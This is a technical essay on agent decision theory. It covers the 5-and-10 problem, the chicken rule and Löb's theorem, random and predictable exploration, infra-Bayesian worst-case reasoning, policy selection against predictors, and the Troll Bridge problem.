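| 1 | 0 | Yes, 5 and 1 are both above 0 | the $5 |
| 0 | 1 | No, 0 is not above 1 | the $10 |
| 100 | 3 | Yes, 5 and 100 are both above 3 | the $5 |
| 100 | 7 | No, 5 is not above 7 | the $10 |
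| ∞ | ∞ | No, 5 is not above ∞ | the $10 |

The first row works like the nine-line argument. If PA refuted taking the $10, the agent would store 0 for that action and not take it, so by Löb's theorem PA does refute it. In the second row, the same kind of argument refutes taking the $5 instead, and this self-fulfilling proof helps the agent make the right choice.

In the last row, a refutation of the $10 would make the agent store ∞ for it. The true payoff of the $5 is 5, which is not more than ∞, so the agent would not reject the $10 in favour of the $5, and Löb's theorem could not be applied.

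A designer who knows that the $5 pays 5 can pick a safe number for the $10, such as 7. But a designer who knows the payoffs hardly needs the agent. Benson-Tilsen therefore asks which orders work when the designer knows only the list of options and the list of possible payoffs. His corollary is that the only orders that guarantee the best result are those in which, for every option, the agent tries ∞ first, or the largest possible payoff if there is one.

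Suppose option A has the lowest first-tried payoff, and some possible payoff y is higher than that. Another option, B, might truly pay y. B then dominates A, so the agent never takes A, even if A pays far more than y.

U is never infinite, so "if A = a, then U = ∞" is true only if the agent does not take a, and PA proves it only if PA proves that the agent does not take a. An agent that first looks for a proof of this statement is therefore checking whether PA proves that it will not take a. If PA does, the agent stores an infinite payoff for a, which is higher than any true payoff. This check is the chicken rule in another form. The provability-logic agent does the same with the best outcome on its list, so both designs still contain the rule, though neither states it as a separate step.

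### Every agent that always wins

The corollary covers only agents that store one payoff per option. Benson-Tilsen later gave a more general argument that, at least under certain assumptions, other kinds of agents can't do without the rule either.

The agent may now be any algorithm that halts, but it can learn about its environment only by asking an oracle whether PA proves "if A = a, then U = u". PA must be able to prove the true payoff of each option. For each option, the oracle then confirms either only the true payoff or, if PA proves that the agent doesn't take that option, every payoff.

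To predict what the agent does, we first suppose that PA refutes every option and see which one the agent would take. We then replace the answers about that option with its true payoff and see what the agent would take now. We repeat this until the agent picks an option it has already picked. He proves that the agent actually takes this option.

Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem the agent takes the $5 when PA refutes both bills. Now fill in the true payoff of the $5, leaving the $10 refuted. There are two possibilities:

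- **The agent takes the $5 again.** This is a repeat, so it takes the $5 in reality. The payoff of the $10 never entered the calculation, so the agent would also leave the bill if it were worth a million.
- **The agent takes the $10, because PA refutes it.** Now fill in the payoff of the $10. Both payoffs are correct, and the agent can compare them and take the $10.

An agent therefore learns an option's payoff only if it would take that option after seeing a proof that it won't. If there is an option it wouldn't take even then, that option is the best one in some simple environment, and the agent fails to take it there. So an agent that does well in all simple environments has to apply the chicken rule to each option in turn and then take the best. It has some freedom in the order of its checks, which may depend on the payoffs it has already learned.

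It seems, then, that agents of this kind don't need an explicit clause, but they do need something that has the same effect. The assumptions leave out games between several agents with oracles, where PA may be unable to prove any payoff for an option, as happened to Alice with Bob. They also leave out real programs, which can't consult an oracle and so don't know everything that PA proves.

### What the hidden rule makes the agent imagine

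Hiding the rule doesn't remove its side effects. Fallenstein worried that when agents of this kind consider an option they don't take, they assume they would take it only because the rule had fired, and gave an example with a provability-logic agent. Taking the $5 pays 5 as usual. Taking the $10 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays 0.

A program that simply takes the $10 gets 10, because a sound system can't prove that it leaves the bill. The provability-logic agent takes the $5. The reason is that PA proves "if the agent takes the $10, then PA proves that it doesn't", by another use of Löb's theorem:

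1. Suppose PA proves this conditional. Then PA also proves that the $10 pays 0, since that is what it pays when PA refutes it.
2. Suppose the agent takes the $10. It must have found a proof that the $10 pays 10 or 5. It can't have searched any further down, because at 5 it would have found the honest proof about the $5.
3. PA now proves two different payoffs for the $10, so it proves that the agent leaves it.
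4. The conditional therefore follows from its own provability, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it.

So PA proves that the $10 pays 0, and the agent prefers the $5. The agent has no sign of a problem, because PA proves exactly one payoff for each bill. The proof is also valid. PA proves that the agent takes the $10 only in the hypothetical case where PA refutes that action, and in that case the bill is worth nothing. But most people who wonder what would happen if they took a $10 bill don't mean to suppose that arithmetic is inconsistent.

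### Uncertainty about an unfinished deliberation

Benson-Tilsen's results concern agents that automatically believe everything that follows from their beliefs. No real agent does this. While a real agent is still thinking, it doesn't know what it will conclude.

The commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* who called exploration a hack had this uncertainty in mind, since someone who hasn't finished thinking could still come across a good argument for any option. That wouldn't replace the trials a bandit algorithm needs, but it might keep every option possible. The post's author agreed that exploration is a hack, but thought that keeping an agent from being dogmatic is a separate problem from how it should form counterfactuals, and was happy to rely on exploration for now.

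The author's distinction matters because unfinished deliberation may give every option a positive probability and still give an option the wrong value. Suppose an agent can take a sure $6 or a box that is equally likely to hold $10 or nothing. The contents depend on a calculation the agent has not finished. It expects to take the box only if the calculation shows that the box is full, so it expects $10 conditional on taking the box. If it runs out of time and acts on that figure, it gives up $6 for a box worth $5 on average. The conditional expectation is well defined, but it covers only the cases where the agent found a good reason to take the box.

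Random exploration doesn't have this bias, because a random draw doesn't depend on what is in the box. An agent that faced such boxes every day might learn to correct for the bias, but only by taking some boxes before finishing the calculation. Uncertainty also doesn't help against Garrabrant's rich trader, who loses money only when the agent takes the $10.

### Testing only what promises more

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, define a reward only for the option the agent takes and set aside the question of what reward an untaken option would have given. The agent faces a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. At each decision, it chooses an option and estimates the reward for that choice.

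The agent is judged against a set of hypotheses, for instance all those that a program can compute within some time limit. On each day, a hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- **It doesn't overestimate.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **It has grounds for rejecting hypotheses.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days, the agent has to follow its recommendation infinitely often. On those tests, the rewards have to fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

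Let the $5 be a reward of 0.25 and the $10 a reward of 0.5. Suppose an agent always takes the $5 and estimates 0.25. The hypothesis that taking the $10 yields 0.5 predicts more than the agent's estimate every day, so the agent has to test it. Every test yields 0.5, so the agent never gets grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. From some day on, then, the agent's estimate must be at least 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn 0.5 on average, which it can do only by taking the $10 on nearly all days.

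The rich trader can't block this agent, because a low promise has no influence on whether the agent tests a high one.

The agent also has less to test than one that explores at random. Once it takes the $10 and estimates 0.5, it doesn't have to test the hypothesis "take the $5 and get 0.25". In general, it never has to test a hypothesis whose promised reward exceeds the agent's estimate on only finitely many days.

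But the set of hypotheses also contains false ones, such as "take the $5 and get 1", which promises more than 0.5 every day. The agent has to take the $5 infinitely often to show that this promise is false. The same goes for every option that is always available, as long as the agent's estimate keeps falling below 1, so the agent still has to keep trying these options forever, though it can try them more and more rarely.

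Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each day, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder. That hypothesis pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a daily allowance. One suitable rule gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n·i²) on day n, so the daily total shrinks towards zero, but no hypothesis is permanently shut out.

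This makes a hypothesis lose money when it wins with a false promise. Suppose "take the $5 and get 1" is first in the list, so its allowance over a million days is about 14.4. Once the correct hypothesis about the $10 has enough money to bid 0.5, the false one must bid at least 0.5 to win and gets back only 0.25, a loss of at least 0.25 each time. It can therefore make the agent take the $5 fewer than 60 times over that period. Random exploration with ε = 0.01 would make the agent take the $5 about 5,000 times.

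However, a good hypothesis far down the list may take a very long time to win an auction. Suppose only hypothesis 100 recommends the $10, while hypothesis 1 correctly promises 0.25 for the $5. Hypothesis 100 must save more than 0.25 to win its first auction. Under the same rule, this takes about e²⁵⁰⁰ days, a number with more than a thousand digits. A larger allowance shortens the wait but also funds more tests of false hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit.

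The theory doesn't protect an agent from fatal mistakes either. It counts only today's reward, so an option with a high reward today looks good even if it ruins every later day. And if a hypothesis promises a reward of 1 for an option that would destroy the agent, the agent has to test that hypothesis too.

The tests need not be random. Bandit theorists often require an agent to minimize its regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best option would have paid, and in problems with a predictor this can require randomizing. Oesterheld and colleagues agree that artificial agents can almost always randomize in practice, but they don't think rationality should depend on it. They also describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which minimizing regret is a mistake. If the agent takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 pays ¼ + p/2 and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes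 option 2 has no regret but earns only ¼, while one that always takes option 1 has a regret of ¼ and earns ¾.

### An infinite reward for contradicting a prediction

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed largely by Vanessa Kosoy, gives the agent hypotheses that describe only part of the world. A hypothesis might be that every second digit in a sequence comes from a fair coin, with the other digits left completely open. Formally, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a plan by its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the theory's main motivation was to prove that a learner does well in general environments. An ordinary Bayesian learner has such guarantees mainly when one of its hypotheses is exactly right, which is unlikely if the world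 contains the learner itself.

When the world contains a prediction of the agent, the theory uses a device known as the Nirvana trick. If the agent does something that contradicts the prediction, it receives an infinite reward. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the following payoffs:

| | The predictor expects one box | The predictor expects both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | ∞ |
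| The agent takes both boxes | ∞ | 1,000 |

The agent compares the worst case in each row, which is 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, so it takes one box. It never chooses an action for its infinite reward, because the same row always contains a lower one. The infinite rewards only remove from consideration the cases where the prediction is wrong.

The same calculation works for the 5-and-10 problem if the agent considers both a prediction that it takes the $5 and a prediction that it takes the $10. The worst case is 10 for taking the $10 and 5 for taking the $5. A prediction that the agent will take the $5 can't lower the value of taking the $10, whereas a proof in PA that the agent takes the $5 allowed the conclusion that taking the $10 yields nothing.

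If the agent considers only the prediction that it takes the $5, taking the $10 has no case with a finite reward. The worst-case reward for the $10 is then infinite, so the agent takes the $10. This is the chicken rule again, and the infinite reward has the same role as the infinite payoff in Benson-Tilsen's search order.

One LessWrong reader found the trick artificial and asked why the designer doesn't cross out the inconsistent cases by hand. For a table with four entries, that would have the same effect. The infinite reward is more useful as a general rule that the agent can apply to hypotheses nobody has checked individually, but the hypotheses still have to specify which parts of the world are predictions of the agent.

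With the trick, the agent doesn't have to take an option just to keep it possible, because each hypothesis assigns a value to every plan, including those the agent won't follow. But the agent still doesn't know what the $10 pays, and whether it tries the $10 to find out depends on how the designer represents that ignorance. Suppose there are N rounds, the $5 is known to pay 5, and the $10 pays either 10 every round or 0 every round. The agent can always take the $5, for a total of 5N, or it can try the $10 once and then stay with whichever bill is better.

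- **One hypothesis that leaves the payoff open.** In the worst case the $10 pays 0, so trying it gives 5N − 5. This is less than 5N however long the agent has, and it never tries the $10.
- **Two hypotheses with equal weight.** Trying the $10 gives 10N if it pays 10 and 5N − 5 if it pays 0, which averages 7.5N − 2.5. With two or more rounds this beats 5N, so the agent tries the $10 once, on purpose.

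Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, report that infra-Bayesian agents outperform classical reinforcement learning in the worst case, as one would hope of agents that plan for it. But the first of the two calculations shows that the same caution can leave an agent with the $5 for ever, which is the mistake exploration was meant to prevent.

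The second agent can also take danger into account, unlike one that explores at a fixed rate ε. Suppose it has two hypotheses, that the $10 pays 10 every round or that touching it destroys the agent, leaving it with nothing. If the agent gives the second hypothesis a weight of w, trying the $10 is worth 10N(1 − w), which is more than 5N only if w is below one half. If w is higher, the agent leaves the bill alone and never learns whether it was safe.

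## What a forced action reveals when others predict the agent

In the 5-and-10 problem, the $10 bill is worth $10 whether the agent chose it or a safeguard forced the choice. But why the agent takes an action can matter once something in the environment predicts the agent. A predictor may foresee what the agent will choose without foreseeing what a random draw will make it do, so it may respond differently to the same action. Garrabrant points out that an agent that explores can take each option either because it looks best or because the exploration rule fired. These two ways of acting may take different amounts of computing time and, more importantly, may make the agent more or less predictable.

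### Random replacement as a device in proofs

In the 2011 comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader suggested testing for silly conditionals by giving the agent a very low probability of acting at random. Slepnev replied that people on the decision theory mailing list had already considered this. The copies of the agent would have to use correlated random numbers, which he thought unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

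The reader answered that the agent need not actually act at random, because the randomness could serve merely "as an aid in proofs". We assume that each agent has a small, independent probability p of being swapped for a program that acts at random. We then try to prove that the probability of outcome Y, given action X, approaches 1 as p approaches 0. As with real exploration, X has a probability above zero for every p we consider, so the principle of explosion doesn't apply.

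Newcomb's problem shows why the word "independent" matters. The environment runs the agent's program once to predict the choice and once to make it. Suppose the agent takes both boxes unless the random program replaces it, and the random program picks each option half the time.

If the two runs are replaced independently, the predictor expects one box with probability p/2, whatever the agent then does. The second box therefore holds $1,000,000 with probability p/2:

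- Taking one box is worth 1,000,000 × p/2 = 500,000p.
- Taking both boxes is worth 1,000 + 500,000p.

Taking both is better by $1,000 for every p. With p = 0.01, the values are $5,000 and $6,000. Shrinking p doesn't help, since they then approach $0 and $1,000.

Now suppose the random program always replaces both runs together and makes the same choice in each. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent should take one.

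The reader assumed independent replacement but still concluded that the agent should take one box. By the reader's calculation, an agent that takes one box finds the million with probability 1 − p/2, whereas the calculation above gives p/2. The reader seems to have assumed that a working predictor would be right even when the agent's choice was random, and so would foresee the replacement. Slepnev said he couldn't parse the reader's calculation. He agreed that joint replacement solves Newcomb's problem but found the assumption too strong. He also suspected that independent replacement wouldn't work, which the calculation above supports.

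The reader replied that we can define the probabilities however we like, since nobody has to build the random device. This is reasonable for Newcomb's program, which visibly calls the same subroutine twice. In general, though, we would first have to find every place in the world where the agent's algorithm runs. The proof-based design was meant to make that unnecessary. Slepnev wanted a "crisp" solution that didn't rely on the agent's fuzzy reasoning to separate the agent from the rest of the universe.

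A proof-based agent needs no random device to get the same values as joint replacement, because PA can prove that both runs give the same output. But if a designer gave each run its own random number, PA could no longer prove that the runs agree, so it would prove neither payoff and the agent would give up.

### Copies that explore together or separately

The same distinction matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of an agent. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents play many rounds, explore with probability p, and estimate each action's value by its average payoff so far.

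If the copies explore independently, the other copy cooperates with some probability q, whatever this one does. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, so it always wins. If they explore together, they always make the same move, and the agent compares 3 with 1. With p = 0.01, the estimates are:

| | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
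| Independent exploration, copies usually cooperate | 2.985 | 4.98 |
| Independent exploration, copies usually defect | 0.015 | 1.02 |
| Shared exploration | 3 | 1 |

Two copies that start out cooperating and explore independently will therefore learn to defect. Each one gets almost 5 from its occasional defections, because the other copy is still cooperating at the time. Once both defect regularly, they get about 1 per round instead of about 3. The data that misled them accurately described what happens when *one* copy defects, but when the program they share switches to defecting, both copies defect.

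A proof-based agent again makes the same choice as an agent using shared exploration. Both copies run the same program, so PA proves "if I cooperate, I get 3" and "if I defect, I get 1", and the agent cooperates. Slepnev called this case trivial for an agent with an oracle, but said he had no way at all to start on the case where the two players' payoffs differ.

Partly shared exploration may be enough. Suppose that when one copy explores, the other is forced into the same action with probability c and otherwise follows its habit. If we ignore the rare cases where the other copy explores on its own, an agent that usually defects averages 3c when it explores cooperation, compared with its usual 1, so it learns to cooperate if c is above 1/3. An agent that usually cooperates averages 5 − 4c when it explores defection, compared with its usual 3, so it keeps cooperating only if c is above 1/2.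 Between 1/3 and 1/2, whichever action the agent usually takes, the other one looks better. In Newcomb's problem, the threshold is only 0.001 for either habit, because the million is much larger than the thousand.

Slepnev's worry about correlated random numbers does not apply to exact copies of Garrabrant's deterministic agent. That agent explores when its market's price for an action falls below ε, and an exact copy has the same prices, so the two explore on the same days. Problems arise with agents that are similar but not identical, such as an opponent Garrabrant describes that has about the same power and tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts out cooperating, its exploratory defections are uncorrelated with the opponent's predictions, so they earn high rewards and the agent learns to defect. The opponent then predicts defection more and more often, but the agent treats this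 as independent of its own action.

### A predictor no stronger than the agent

Garrabrant also gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is the agent's own market. Write Aₙ for the bill the agent takes on day n, 5 or 10, and Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) for the market's probability that it takes the $5. The payoff is:

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000

The agent gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one for being *predicted* to take the $5. With ε = 0.01, an agent that takes the $5 except when its rule forces the $10 has a predicted probability of about 0.99, while an agent with the opposite habit has one of about 0.01. The payoffs are then:

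| | Usually takes the $5 | Usually takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff on a day it takes the $5 | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Payoff on a day it takes the $10 | 0.109 | 0.011 |

The agent would earn the most by usually taking the $5. But it can look up the price Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) before it acts, and that price is the same whichever bill it takes that day, because the market has no information about whether the agent is about to explore. The agent therefore compares the two payoffs within a column, where the $10 always pays 0.005 more. It learns to take the $10 nearly every day and earns about 0.011 a day, when it could have earned about 0.104.

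More exploration wouldn't correct this mistake. In the original problem, the trader who kept the agent away from the $10 relied on a lack of data. Here the agent has plenty of data about both bills. But it never sees what happens when it takes the $5 *and the market expects it to*, unless it already takes the $5 habitually.

A causal decision theorist might say that the agent has learned the right lesson, since its action doesn't affect a prediction that has already been made. But what the agent learns also depends on whether the predictor can foresee exploration. Garrabrant considers a much stronger predictor that can. It rewards the agent for exploring into the $5 and punishes it for exploring into the $10, so an agent learning from those payoffs should settle on the $5. (Garrabrant's post says the $10 here, apparently by mistake.) A causal theorist would then have to say that exploration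 misled the agent, because the predictor knew the result of the supposedly random choice. So neither side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem can rely on exploration to give the answer it considers correct with every predictor.

The problem also arises outside markets. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study reinforcement learning agents that estimate the value of each action, and prove that in problems like Newcomb's, any policy they converge to is *ratifiable*, meaning that it only chooses actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box fails this test, because the predictor has filled the second box for an agent with that policy, and taking both would bring $1,000 more. Always taking the $5 in Garrabrant's problem fails in the same way.

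### Exploring in a way that others can predict

Ordinary exploration only shows what happens when the agent takes an action *unpredictably*. In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Abram Demski proposed that the agent could instead explore using a pseudorandom source that others can easily predict. A predictor in Newcomb's problem would then foresee the agent taking only the opaque box and would fill it. The agent would see the result and learn that predictably taking one box pays well.

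Demski identifies two difficulties. First, if the exploration is easy to predict, the agent's own market can predict it too. The agent then knows which action it will take, and its expected payoffs for the other actions may again be undefined or wrong, which is the problem exploration was supposed to solve. Second, in games, an opponent that can see the agent is about to cooperate can safely defect, so the agent finds that predictable cooperation leads to low payoffs and learns to defect.

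For games, Demski suggests exploring over *policies* instead of single actions. A policy might set the agent's probability of cooperating based on its estimate of how likely the other player is to cooperate. His example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than that estimate.

With the payoffs used above, suppose that an opponent cooperates with probability x and NicerBot correctly predicts this. Leaving out NicerBot's small bonus, both cooperate with probability x, and the opponent's expected payoff is:

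3x² + 5x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 3x − x²

This rises from 1 when the opponent never cooperates to 3 when it always does. An opponent that understands NicerBot therefore has a reason to cooperate, and the agent can learn that being NicerBot is beneficial. The bonus makes each of two NicerBots try to be slightly more cooperative than the other until both always cooperate. It also makes NicerBot slightly exploitable. With a bonus of 0.01, NicerBot always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time, and that opponent gets 3.02.

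However, many opponents wouldn't respond this way. Demski notes that the usual agents built on logical inductors would defect against NicerBot. A cleverer opponent might also defect, holding out for a "NicerBot++" that cooperates much more often than the opponent does. Such an opponent can teach the agent which policy to adopt by rewarding some policies and punishing others. Policy exploration therefore gives the agent useful information only if the other player responds to the policy it currently sees and doesn't try to shape what the agent learns.

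Demski addresses the other difficulty by letting an earlier state of the market make the decision. Exploration can be unpredictable to a market that has run for a short time but predictable to other agents that have run for longer. Using the earlier state alone would make the agent less intelligent, so he combines it with policy exploration. The early market chooses a policy, and the agent then runs the market for longer and applies the policy to what it has learned.

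### Choosing a policy before thinking for longer

Demski, writing as abramdemski (2017), developed this design in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. On day n, the agent uses its logical inductor's prices from a much earlier day f(n), for example log n, to estimate the expected payoff of each policy on a list. It chooses the policy with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by picking one at random instead, in a way that the earlier inductor can't predict. It then feeds the inductor's state on day n into the chosen policy, which returns an action. The list grows slowly so that the earlier inductor has time to learn what each policy is worth.

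This should solve Garrabrant's problem with the equal-strength predictor. By day n, the market has had enough time to compute which policy the earlier market chose. If the agent tries the policy "always take the $5", the price Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) rises to nearly 1 and the payoff is about 0.105. If it tries "always take the $10", the payoff is about 0.01. A forced policy now gets the same response as a chosen one, so the agent learns the right values.

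Demski applies the design to Agent Simulates Predictor, a Newcomb problem in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor and can work out exactly what the predictor will do. An agent that uses all its time before deciding treats the contents of the boxes as settled and takes both, and the predictor learns to expect this. With policy selection, the agent commits to a policy at a stage that the predictor can simulate, and it does best by predictably taking one box. If the predictor fills the second box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box, the agent can choose a policy that does so with a probability just above 95%, which earns up to $50 more on average than always taking one box.

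Policy selection also helps when even foreseeable exploration over actions would fail. Garrabrant describes a problem in which the agent knows a random bit, 0 or 1, and a very powerful predictor doesn't. The agent gets the value of the bill it takes, and if the bit is 1, it also gets up to 100, depending on how likely the predictor thinks the agent is to take the $5 when the bit is 0. The total is again divided by 1,000. The prediction affects the payoff only when the bit is 1, and the agent then can't change what it would have done had the bit been 0. An agent that learns about single actions therefore always takes the $10 and earns 0.01. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which earns 0.0575 on average. The agent can find this policy if it chooses a policy before it knows the bit.

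Garrabrant thinks situations like this are common. Someone who doesn't know a secret may still want to act as if they might know one, so that their behaviour gives nothing away when they do. He says poker is all about this.

The main weakness of policy selection is the choice of f. If the agent chooses its policy too early, the market's prices are still chaotic, and if it chooses too late, the prices may already reflect facts the agent would have done better to ignore, such as the contents of a box. An f that grows slowly handles more problems but makes the agent learn slowly. With f(n) = ln n, the agent has to reach about day 10⁴³ before it chooses policies using a market that has run for 100 days.

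Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and offers no general way to choose f. In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested adding a layer in which an even earlier market decides how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra layers give more protection against learning something too soon but leave the earliest market more likely to make a silly decision. He thinks no general solution exists, because a designer would already have to know which information the agent should take into account. He seems right that there is no universal rule, but particular choices of f might still work well on the problems an agent is likely to face.

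Demski later became more pessimistic about games. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) discusses the earlier hope that an agent could choose a policy that gives others a reason to cooperate, and concludes that this doesn't work without further conceptual breakthroughs. Policy selection remains a plausible repair when the predictor only responds to the agent, but it is much less convincing when the predictor is also an agent choosing a policy.

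It also doesn't carry over easily to proof-based agents. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* describes a predictor that searches for a proof that the agent takes one box, using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The agent uses only PA but has much more time. If it stopped thinking early, it could prove that taking one box leaves a short proof for the predictor to find, and it would get the million. But it must stop early enough that the predictor can still prove what it does, and late enough to have checked that the predictor's conclusions are sound. The commenter thought the bounded form of Löb's theorem made it very unlikely that the agent could do both. A logical inductor is in a better position because it can learn to trust a stronger system's predictions without proving that they are sound.

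### Where a proof-based agent takes the other bill

The proof-based design did well in Newcomb's problem and against copies, but it has a similar fault. Fallenstein found it by asking when a proof-based agent with an oracle *would* take an option it doesn't take.

The analysis uses models of PA, which are collections of objects with addition and multiplication operations that satisfy all of PA's axioms. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Other models also contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. PA proves a statement exactly when it is true in every model. In some models, the statement "PA proves 0 = 1" is true because one of the extra numbers meets PA's definition of a code for such a proof. The proof would be infinitely long, so nobody could write it down.

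PA therefore proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets u" exactly when the agent gets u in every model in which it takes the $10. If there were no such model, every payoff would be provable by the principle of explosion. The chicken rule guarantees at least one. But if the agent actually takes the $5, the only models in which it takes the $10 are those in which "PA proves that the agent does not take the $10" is true. In those models the chicken rule forces the agent to take the $10, so the agent evaluates the $10 entirely by what happens when it is forced to take it.

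Forcing an action does no harm in Newcomb's problem. Both runs use the same program, so in a model where the rule forces the agent to take both boxes, it does so in both runs. The predictor therefore foresees the forced action, as it does with shared exploration. The same holds for exact copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a proof-based agent gets the right answer in both problems.

It does harm when the environment distinguishes forced actions from chosen ones, as in Fallenstein's variant of the 5-and-10 problem, where the $10 pays nothing if PA proves that the agent leaves it. The agent takes the $5 there. In terms of models, the possible cases are:

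| Agent takes | "PA proves that the agent leaves the $10" | Payoff | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| the $5 | False | 5 | The ordinary numbers |
| the $10 | True | 0 | Every model in which the agent takes the $10 |
| the $10 | False | 10 | No model |

The agent would need to consider the case in the last row, but no model of PA contains that case for this agent, so its calculation leaves the case out. The payoff of 0 is correct when the action is forced but misleading when the agent chooses it.

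Fallenstein questions how bad this is, since one can defeat any agent with a problem that rewards every action except the one it takes. But that agent couldn't have done better by acting differently, because the problem would have punished its other action too, whereas the agent in the 5-and-10 variant seemingly could have had 10. The argument applies only to an agent that uses PA, so stronger axioms might help with the 5-and-10 variant, but one can define a matching problem for the stronger system.

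An agent that explores at random would do better here. If PA is sound, it can't prove that the agent leaves the $10 when the agent takes it. The agent therefore gets a payoff of 10 every time exploration makes it take the $10, and it learns to prefer that bill. In Newcomb's problem with independent exploration, the random explorer did worse than the agent using the chicken rule. Each safeguard misleads the agent when the environment responds to the difference between its forced and chosen actions. That difference is unpredictability for random exploration and a supposed proof for the chicken rule.

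### A hidden exploration step

*Musings on Exploration* (2018) claims that proof-based agents also explore, through the chicken rule, even when the rule is only implicit in the order of their search. A logical inductor agent explores with a small probability in the actual world, while a proof-based agent explores only in other models of PA. Both agents evaluate an option they don't take by conditioning on the few cases in which they do take it. The post objects that a conditional is not a counterfactual.

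The comparison seems to describe correctly how the two designs evaluate options, but calling both "exploration" could be misleading because the proof-based agent never tries the option.

The post also warns that conditional estimates are poor for any rare action, even if its probability isn't zero. The agent computes these estimates by dividing by the action's probability, which magnifies any error in the numerator. If the agent takes an option with probability 0.005, an error of 0.001 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.2 in the estimated payoff. So even in a problem without predictors, the agent's estimates are least reliable for the actions it usually avoids.

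A comment on the post says that most of the exploration a logical inductor agent learns from happens outside its own lifetime. An agent with a very large brain can simulate a slightly smaller one facing the same kind of problem and see what happens when that one explores. This explains how exploration can help in a one-shot decision. But if the smaller agent also took the action only because it was exploring, the simulation still doesn't show what happens when an agent predictably *chooses* it.

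The post expects agents to remove explicit exploration steps from their own code because exploring risks disaster. A commenter doubted this, since an agent might see that it needs the chicken rule to reason about other actions, and keeping the rule does no harm if it never fires. The commenter compares this choice to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent can see whether the million dollars is there before choosing, and the predictor decides whether to put it there by predicting what the agent would do on seeing it. What the agent would do in a situation that never arises can thus affect the situation it is in. Similarly, the agent's willingness to defy a proof about its own action lets it reason when it sees no such proof.

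The same commenter thought the safeguards might turn out to be less closely analogous once they were better understood. Löb's theorem shapes most of what researchers know about proof-based agents, but it doesn't hold if "PA proves P" is replaced with "the agent gives P a probability of at least 95%".

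## Troll Bridge as a test of both safeguards

Random exploration and the chicken rule both keep an agent from proving that it will leave the $10, which blocks the argument that led it to take the $5. But Löb's theorem can produce other kinds of bad arguments. In Troll Bridge, an agent with either safeguard can prove that a bridge would blow up if it crossed, although it could have crossed safely.

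The result is Sam Eisenstat's, and Abram Demski explains it in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent wants to get to the other side of a river. It can wade through the stream, which is unpleasant and pays 0, or cross a bridge, which pays 10. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", and the agent then gets −10. In the simplest version, the dumb reason is unsound logic, and the troll only checks whether PA is inconsistent:

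| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses | 10 | −10 |
| The agent doesn't cross | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone believes that PA is consistent. If they are right, a program that simply crosses gets 10.

### A proof that the bridge will explode

Demski's first agent is proof-based. It looks for a proof of the best payoff first, works its way down, and stays off the bridge if it finds nothing better. This search order contains an implicit chicken rule, so the agent does well in the 5-and-10 problem. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

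1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent's code lets it cross only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 10 or a proof that crossing pays 0.
4. Either proof conflicts with X, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. By the principle of explosion, PA then proves that crossing pays 10. The agent crosses if such a proof exists, and PA can prove this from the code. So PA also proves that the agent crosses.
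6. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. Lines 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10, which is X. So if PA proves X, then X is true.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

PA also proves that not crossing pays 0. If PA is consistent, the agent therefore stays off the bridge.

Demski's post leaves out line 5, which readers worked out in the comments. It also applies Löb's theorem while supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter objected that this isn't valid in general, because "if A, then (□B → B)" doesn't imply "if A, then B". The order above avoids the problem by finishing with the supposition in line 2 before using the theorem.

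Demski objects to this agent's reasoning, not to its staying off the bridge. The agent acts only on what it can prove, and it can't prove that its own logic, PA, is consistent, so it can't prove that crossing is safe. But it ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain that the bridge would explode. It also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

Fallenstein's analysis of models explains the certainty. The agent evaluates crossing only in models of PA in which it crosses, and "PA is inconsistent" is true in all of them. Unlike the payoff in Fallenstein's variant of the 5-and-10 problem, the troll's check depends on a statement about arithmetic that doesn't mention the agent.

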